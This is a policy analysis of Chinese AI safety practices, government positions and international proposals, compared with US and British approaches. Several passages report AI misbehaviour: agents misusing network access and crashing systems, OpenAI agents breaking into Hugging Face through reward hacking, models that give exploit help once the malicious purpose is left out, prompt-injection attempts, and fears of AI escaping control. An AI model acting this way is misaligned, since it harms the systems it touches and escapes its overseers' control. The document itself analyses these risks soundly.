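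Seventeen companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance, the trade body that tests models with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. According to Longterm Wiki, the pledge largely matches what companies elsewhere have promised, but it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. It has still helped China's reputation, and China Daily pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted it.

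Concordia AI notes that CAICT has a central role in both corporate commitments and safety evaluations. CAICT could therefore compare what the signatories promised with what they do, but its own tests are voluntary and mostly anonymous. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen companies have signed separate commitments on AI agents and that the alliance has run security tests aimed at cloud providers. Neither the tests nor the additional commitments are an audit of the pledge.

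Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in China and the United States. The China Media Project replied that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies. That may be true, but a more basic problem is that outsiders can seldom tell from the published record whether a Chinese company has tested a model for severe risks.

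### What the companies publish

Only five of China's ten leading AI developers reported safety results with at least one release over the past year, according to Concordia AI's July 2026 report, cited by The Korea Times.

The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted any specific result for a named model, even from a test for rude language, but not a general claim that the company had tested the model. For 22 of the 31 models, the results came out after launch, which is late to learn that an open-weight model is dangerous because people may already have downloaded it.

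The 3.6 percent figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are today, because it includes years when few developers anywhere tested for severe risks. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its more useful finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities in all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports for some of their major models.

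Those three companies also have the highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and a survey, so companies got no credit for tests they did not disclose. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, nor did America's xAI or France's Mistral.

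DeepSeek may have lost credit for safety tests whose results it did not publish. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that the company had tested its models internally for frontier risks. Private tests may lead a developer to fix a problem, but they don't help a hospital or bank decide what to let a downloaded model do.

According to Colville, many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers. Companies have disclosed that agents misused network access, crashed internal systems or unexpectedly browsed other companies' services, but in the technical papers he read, no company reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured sandbox.

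The same papers are more open about one cause of such behaviour, reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward programming agents reliably, which concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of optimising for an imperfect goal rather than a bug that developers can patch. Western safety researchers have long argued something similar. The Qwen team presented this as an engineering problem and did not refer to a safety pledge, so the disclosure counts may understate how much relevant work company engineers do.

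### New precautions since August 2026

Chinese companies became more visibly careful in the second half of 2026, mainly about hacking. In August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu presented the model as a benefit to defenders.

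Zhipu then delayed publishing the weights so that vetted security partners could check the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the American education company DeepLearning.AI. This is a real change from June, because during the delay defenders could use the model to fix flaws, and Zhipu could still alter or withdraw it.

The company was less successful at staying open about its findings. Chinese companies can disclose only as much as the government allows. Zhipu had listed the flaws on its website and said that all of them were already public. Colville reports that the list later disappeared, and that Zhipu now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

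Moonshot limited the offensive hacking abilities of its newest model in October, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent followed with Hy4 on November 4. The company trained the model on defensive material, such as how to find and fix software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses.

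Leaving dangerous data out of training is a better precaution for an open-weight model than teaching it to refuse. Someone who has the weights can often remove refusals easily, but they need suitable data and further training to restore missing knowledge. Leaving out the data also makes the model less useful to honest users, such as security firms that test systems for weaknesses.

Tencent's own specialists tested Hy4, found no sign of higher hacking risk, and concluded that the model could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier. An ninh Thủ đô mentioned that Tencent has its own threshold for high biological risk, which puts it ahead of most Chinese developers. But Tencent both set the threshold and ran the tests, so its favourable rating of Hy4 means little until outsiders can see where the threshold is. It promised to publish a report on its testing when it released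 the weights.

The draft export controls give companies a commercial reason to keep their models weak at writing malicious code. But they are very unlikely to have influenced Hy4, because Tencent released it less than three weeks after the draft appeared and must have chosen the training data earlier.

ByteDance's work on severe risks is the hardest to assess. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level department with the same rank as Douyin, the company's Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and its reported tasks are finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Such a team could filter out dangerous biology, as the London signatories of IDAIS wanted, but TechNode does not report that it does.

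### Concordia AI's Risk Monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risk. Companies' own assessments follow no common standard and nobody else verifies them, while most outside tests are run only once. Concordia AI tests many developers' models repeatedly, so it can see whether the risks are rising or falling.

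Chinese AI companies are moving in the wrong direction, according to Concordia AI. In May, in its platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, it warned that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC in July, and in August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A risk index can rise severalfold because models become more capable or because their safeguards get worse. Concordia AI had just found that safeguards against misuse were improving, so growing capability is the more likely reason for any rise in misuse risk. A new version of a platform may also measure risk differently.

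### American and British tests

Foreign governments have tested Chinese models in more detail than most of the models' developers have in public. In 2025 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That assessment is now mostly out of date. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the model was cheaper than a comparable American one in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI still put it about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder was sceptical, because an independent index showed a roughly constant gap and CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

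In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its ability. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 66 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

To check GLM-5.2's safeguards, the testers wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. They then gave it ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a flaw in a browser engine, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. A criminal could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request.

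In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI measured how willing and detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct, so the result shows weak safeguards but not that the model could help make a weapon. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' extra filters but did not test Zhipu's own online service, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to that service. It is still a fair way to judge the downloaded model, which comes without such filters.

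Criminals can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. In its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none succeeded.

Later that month, the American and British institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They gave each model access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to attack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times.

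The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one success shows only that it could take over a small, badly protected business. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result. The leading models achieved this for 20 flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests.

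The institutes published these results on July 23, after Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights by July 27. Moonshot went ahead with the release. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot used a custom licence, which might influence law-abiding companies but not criminals.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2, an open model, trails closed models at hacking by four months on 70 short tasks and by nearly seven months on longer simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months. The institute would not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Axios' August report on GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese company was quickly catching up with American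 models.

People whom Graylin and colleagues met in China argued that American chip controls undermine safety by leaving less computing power for it. This probably explains some of the Chinese laboratories' limited testing, since a thorough evaluation requires many tests and skilled staff. But the British institute calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, a shortage of chips is a weak reason for publishing no results at all.

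### What a company cannot undo

A company that runs its model as an online service can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards or shut the service down. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The best it can do is make the model less dangerous before release.

The institute also acknowledges the benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, requires access to the weights.

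Open models also help defenders, as Zhipu argues, such as a small hospital or a government in a poor country that cannot get access to Mythos. But attackers need only one important flaw that defenders have not fixed, so much depends on who gets the model first. Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3 is therefore a more persuasive defence of openness than its list of flaws.

Xi endorsed open release at WAIC in July, when he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Chinese scholars and officials also present open models as a benefit to the world, and CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, has discussed how far they count as global public goods. In a joint report in November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) instead called open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on China, and compared it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms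 equipment. But it also found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive alternative.

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release open models too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open release brings start-ups attention, investors and talent. It also lets others supply the computing power, which helps companies without enough chips to serve every user themselves. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Jamestown adds that open models widen the market for Chinese chips and carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

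Companies are less committed to openness than the government's language suggests. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot staff told a visitor in May that the research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. ByteDance releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons. It returned to open weights with Qwen 3.8, but asked companies that host the model for a share of their revenue.

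Beijing could stop companies from releasing open models, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because the state already monitors and censors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A cyberattack on China or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen might change officials' minds. Even then, they could require companies to filter training data instead of banning open release.

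Chinese experts also told Webster that American companies, being ahead, would probably run into any extraordinary danger first, giving officials time to block the next Chinese release. This is a sensible argument for a country that is six months behind, but it depends on American companies noticing the danger and telling people about it, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. It also works only for unreleased models, because nobody could recall the copies of a model that Moonshot or Zhipu had already published.

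## How do Chinese positions compare with Western ones?

Comparisons of Chinese and Western positions on AI risk are fairer when they match officials with officials, scientists with scientists and companies with companies. People often compare a Chinese official with an American scientist instead. Chen Yixin, whose ministry protects the Party from its enemies, sounds very different from Geoffrey Hinton, but the director of the CIA would also sound very different from Hinton. The West should not be treated as a single group either, because its governments disagree with each other and with the American laboratories.

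### An early comparison

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. To find the Chinese statements, Wasil and Durgin searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), then for related terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured officials and the academics who advise them. For the United States, they looked mainly at policymakers and at testimony to Congress.

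People in both China and the US have worried about human-level AI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape control. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could end up fighting people. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to uranium and radium, which humanity might have been better off never discovering. In the US, Yoshua Bengio told senators that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", and Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too serious to ignore.

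The main difference was censorship. Under TC260's security requirements, companies had to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row, or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin quoted nothing similar from American officials.

The researchers looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find some in both countries. Their collection can't show how common such views were or how likely the speakers thought a disaster was. They said so themselves and called their method subjective. They finished in July 2024, two years before Xi warned of loss of control and before American executives asked for a slowdown.

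### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's staff set off the dispute over pace in 2026. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company had already written that a meaningful pause would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Some of its researchers then warned that AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. One employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the danger of AI with the wrong goals and gave interviews to Fox and CNN. The blogger Richard Hanania took those interviews as a sign that the cause had spread beyond the internet (in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*).

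Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

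He thought the pause that others had proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want companies to stop training models, and proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
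- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Amodei wanted any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He backed limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

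Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

### Beijing's reply

Replies from Beijing came within two days. The Global Times, a tabloid, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" in a September 13 editorial. Alberto misattributed that phrase to Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", so the paper apparently accepted that the danger was real.

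The next day, a China Daily editorial called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. It compared their plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports. This was a reasonable objection to Amodei's second step, in which companies in democracies would set limits without China.

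That afternoon a Reuters reporter asked the Foreign Ministry, in a single question, about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to the framing and had taken no position on any particular way of pacing AI. That is the safest reading, since Guo did not mention evaluators, thresholds or waiting periods.

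Chinese officials had good reason to dislike Anthropic's framing. In a policy paper on the year 2028, the company wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Kendra Schaefer told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said more bluntly that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

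China Daily also called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit" while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Zhao thinks financial pressure is a poor explanation on its own. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, are already publicly traded, and a company that must show investors growth has a reason to release models faster, while one that can't afford enough computing power may prefer to delay.

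### Trump's reply

Trump rejected restraint as firmly as Beijing did. He said "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), and called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

He was more willing to accept checks on developers. On September 29 he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent evaluator checks them again, and a board committee oversees all of this work. The accord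 is voluntary, and the government appoints no auditor and sets no common test.

American opponents of a slowdown often say that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, found people in the industry who relied on this argument while admitting they knew little about China. The events of September didn't show whether China would slow down. Beijing rejected a plan from an American company that also wanted to deny China chips. Trump did not want a slowdown, so he didn't propose one to Xi when they met, and nobody learned how Xi would have answered.

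### The proposals of November 30

The two companies went further on November 30. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. They wrote that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence if doing so meant people losing control of their future, and they asked other developers to promise the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate and, at the first limit, that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

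OpenAI wanted to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, but they could more easily run such a test on a Chinese open-weight model because they can download it.

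Amodei published a sequel the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The main difference between the two plans, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, is that OpenAI would rely on agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wanted public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and have the power to block their training or release. OpenAI did not explain where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

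His law would also require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days.

Britain's AI Security Institute put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. An American company that waited 90 days with each generation, as in Amodei's plan, could soon lose a lead of that size to a rival that didn't wait, unless the rival depended on copying American models. Amodei therefore wants to keep the chip controls, which are among Beijing's main reasons for distrusting the plan. When Gao Wen and Gong Ke spoke against a slowdown in Hong Kong two days later, they were rejecting a proposal that still called for democracies to stay ahead.

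Some Western safety advocates thought Amodei had asked for too little. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response by the American blogger thezvi, described the safety standard Anthropic hopes to raise the industry to as "woefully inadequate".

### Governments compared

| | China | Trump administration | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
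| Risks named | Political instability, cyberattacks, loss of control | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, uncontrollable agents, losing to China | Misuse and loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, loss of control |
| Slowing down | Rejects American proposals | Rejects it | No pause in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration | AI Act sets duties but no limit on pace |
| Who checks developers | The companies themselves, the CAC, state-backed testers | The companies themselves, auditors they work with, their boards | A government institute, with the companies' cooperation | The companies themselves, under the European Commission's supervision |
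| Open weights | Encourages them | Encouraged American ones in its 2025 AI plan | Its institute sees benefits but warns that release is permanent | Fewer duties, except for the most capable models |
| Preferred forum | The UN and a new organisation of its own | A voluntary accord at home, talks with Beijing | Summits and cooperation between safety institutes | Its own law, and cooperation between safety institutes |

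China's position on pace is closest to the Trump administration's, but its list of dangers has more in common with Europe's. In 2024, the preamble to the EU's AI Act mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models, and TC260 first described AI competing with people for control. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents, and it provides for fines. TC260's Framework, by contrast, has no penalties, and NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* notes that Chinese law does not require companies to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons.

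Britain has the best public testers of the four, but no law requires companies to submit models to them. China's CAC, by contrast, can keep a chatbot off the market, but its compulsory tests mostly cover content.

Chinese officials also trust the state to control AI, whereas Trump trusts companies to police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Chinese officials could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. NDTV adds that the government showed during the pandemic that it could lock down whole cities. Such measures might stop a model in a Chinese data centre if the operators noticed the problem in time, but they would not reach copies of an open-weight model running abroad.

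Chinese and American officials are vague about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2024 four American senators asked congressional committees to define human-level AI and estimate its risks. Chinese leaders have published no estimate. CAICT, a state think tank rather than a ministry, gave loss of control over human-level AI a "medium-low" priority, which is one of the few official rankings from either country.

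China prefers international forums in which developing countries have a large share of the votes. It has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its agreement in July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). According to one commentator, Beijing's aim is to have an equal say when countries set AI standards (The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*).

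### Scientists compared

Scientists disagree within each country about as much as they do between countries. Zeng Yi's public statements are much like Yoshua Bengio's, while Gao Wen said in 2024 that human-level machines were a distant possibility, a view similar to Yann LeCun's. The Chinese and Western scientists who sign the IDAIS statements agree on detailed red lines.

Chinese and Western views may differ more on how the danger would arise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suggests that people in each country imagine a future that suits its resources, since China has factories but too few chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but weaker robotics.

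A researcher who expects the slow route has less reason to support a waiting period, because there would be time to notice problems. But Qian describes only a tendency, which may already be fading. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human involvement, and Xue Lan said in Hong Kong that recursive self-improvement had already begun.

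Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge every accident and every mathematical breakthrough by whether it means human-level AI is close, whereas Chinese leaders consider new evidence without that conclusion in mind. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk blames the science fiction Western developers read when they were young. We can't tell from either explanation who is right. Someone without a theory may weigh the evidence more fairly, but may also fail to connect related events.

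### Companies compared

Leading companies in the two countries have similar stated goals. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building human-level AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, says that Moonshot has the same goal and that other Chinese laboratories have told investors they want to achieve recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously.

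The companies differ more in what they do about safety. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has delayed training its next model. OpenAI paused training and testing its most capable models in September. No major Chinese developer has publicly announced a similar pause in training. Zhipu delayed only the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

One reason, according to Chorzempa, is that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first, so that they can build on the results. This saves money, but many safeguards built for an online service don't work on a model that people have downloaded.

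American companies also differ from one another. Musk backed Amodei, but his company xAI, like Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose more than most developers anywhere, so comparing only those three with Chinese companies exaggerates the difference between the two countries.

### Do the experts agree on the risks?

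Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". He is right that both sides identify similar risks. Version 3.0 of the Framework and Amodei's first essay, published in the same month, both warn about AI that improves itself or breaks into outside systems.

The experts who meet through IDAIS and similar dialogues mostly already worry about these risks, as did the people Wasil and Durgin quoted. Tse helps run some of those dialogues, so he knows the participants well but may hear less from engineers who never attend.

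Amodei thinks a disaster could be possible within 6 to 12 months, while many Chinese experts seem to think regulators have time to adapt. This disagreement about facts affects policy more than differences in framing do. If Amodei is right, China's mandatory standard for agents, which officials are still drafting, could easily come too late. If he is wrong, Gong Ke's reporting system for AI accidents might be enough.

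### Is China's argument about safety or control?

Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that wants the US to stay ahead in technology. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, meaning how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it. The dominant Chinese debate, Lee writes, is about control versus speed. Chinese officials want companies to adopt AI quickly, but fear that its spread will weaken the Party's command over information and society.

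The ministries' behaviour fits this well. Chen Yixin put political security first. The AI+ plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, so when officials care about speed, they partly mean how fast people use AI rather than how fast models improve. Lee adds that Chinese developers worry more about politically sensitive output than about catastrophe, because a violation can end their business much sooner. She finds little support for restraint in the army's public doctrine.

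Her thesis also helps explain why a state that suppresses so many possible harms hasn't tried to slow AI, a question Hanania raised. He gave the example of a Chinese trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto 6* that blurred out smoking and cleavage (probably as a precaution, without an order from anyone). Blurring a trailer has almost no effect on the economy, but slowing AI would reduce China's growth and perhaps end its chance to catch up with the United States.

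The thesis fits Chinese scientists less well. Gao, Gong and Xue argued in Hong Kong about safety and speed, specifically whether regulators can recognise a dangerous model in time. Lee acknowledges that a smaller community in China works on such risks, but thinks it has much less power than the security and industrial ministries. She was writing in September, before the ministries proposed an export ban on AI that escapes sandboxes and copies itself, and before *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival. The proposal and the warning suggest that the community's concerns have spread further into the state than she described.

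"Control" can also mean the Party's control over people or people's control over machines, an ambiguity Lee recognises when she asks whose control Xi has in mind. A rule that makes every agent carry an identity and lets officials shut it down would serve both. American laboratories have a version of this problem. In September, Altman named two main dangers, losing control of AI and one person or company gaining too much power. A system that prevents the first could make the second worse. The American half of Lee's thesis also fits the laboratories better than it fits Trump, who mostly argued about beating China.

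In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months because the CAC had not finished its generative AI measures. That delay supports Lee's view, since the measures dealt mainly with content. A delay over hacking or the risk of a model escaping would count against it. NDTV reports that the government has drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. If regulators used this law to hold back a politically harmless model, they would be choosing safety over speed in the sense that Lee considers American.

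## What has China proposed to and agreed with other governments?

Since 2023, China has made a series of AI proposals to other governments, most of them about giving poorer countries access to the technology. It has agreed to much less than it has proposed. Its broadest reported commitment is to keep humans involved in military decisions, and the only evidence for that commitment is a television interview with an American official.

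### What China proposes

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles, in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. On severe risks, the Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to stay under human control at all times, for governments to test systems according to how risky they are, and for countries to cooperate against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, calls for developing countries to have more say, and supports UN talks on a new international institution.

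The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is longer and more practical. Most of its provisions on shared testing, threat information and emergency response are in one of its 13 points. Much of the rest covers computing infrastructure, data, energy, standards and help for developing countries.

A year later, the World AI Conference ended with a chair's statement, whose full text is in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Four of its 15 points deal with severe risks:

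- Governments should set up the laws, monitoring and emergency systems that Xi had called for in his opening speech, and keep AI under human control.
- Frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, so the world's leading AI companies should develop it with prudence and fit their models with guardrails.
- AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide, and people need to be able to trace what an agent has done.
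- Countries should jointly prevent terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI, and set up crisis and emergency mechanisms "on a global scale".

The request to leading companies applies mostly to American ones. Zhong Yan repeated it almost word for word in the Party press later that month. A global emergency mechanism would be the biggest change, but the statement has no details on who would run it or what would trigger it. The statement also doesn't mention biological weapons, self-improving AI or red lines. Its only call for "urgent actions" concerns the uneven distribution of resources and power. A chair's statement doesn't normally need every delegation's consent, so this one is better evidence of what China wants than of what its guests accepted.

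| Text | On severe risks | On access and capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Human control, testing by level of risk, action against terrorist and criminal misuse | Equal right to develop AI, more say for developing countries |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Shared testing, threat information, emergency response | Infrastructure, data, standards, training |
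| WAIC chair's statement, 2026 | Human control, guardrails, limits on agents, global crisis mechanisms | Trade rules, open supply chains, help based on countries' needs |
| WAICO's stated aims, 2026 | None specific | The main purpose |

### WAICO and the United Nations

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. (Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mainly in the Global South, which would match if China itself was the 29th signatory.)

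The chair's statement still describes WAICO in the future tense. It will have its headquarters in Shanghai, be open to all countries, and help developing countries build, use and govern AI. One of its principles is respect for national sovereignty, which would make it hard for WAICO to inspect a member's laboratories. Its stated aims don't suggest that it plans such inspections.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's insistence that the UN play the central role. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes WAICO as a sign of China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Chinese officials describe it more modestly, as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

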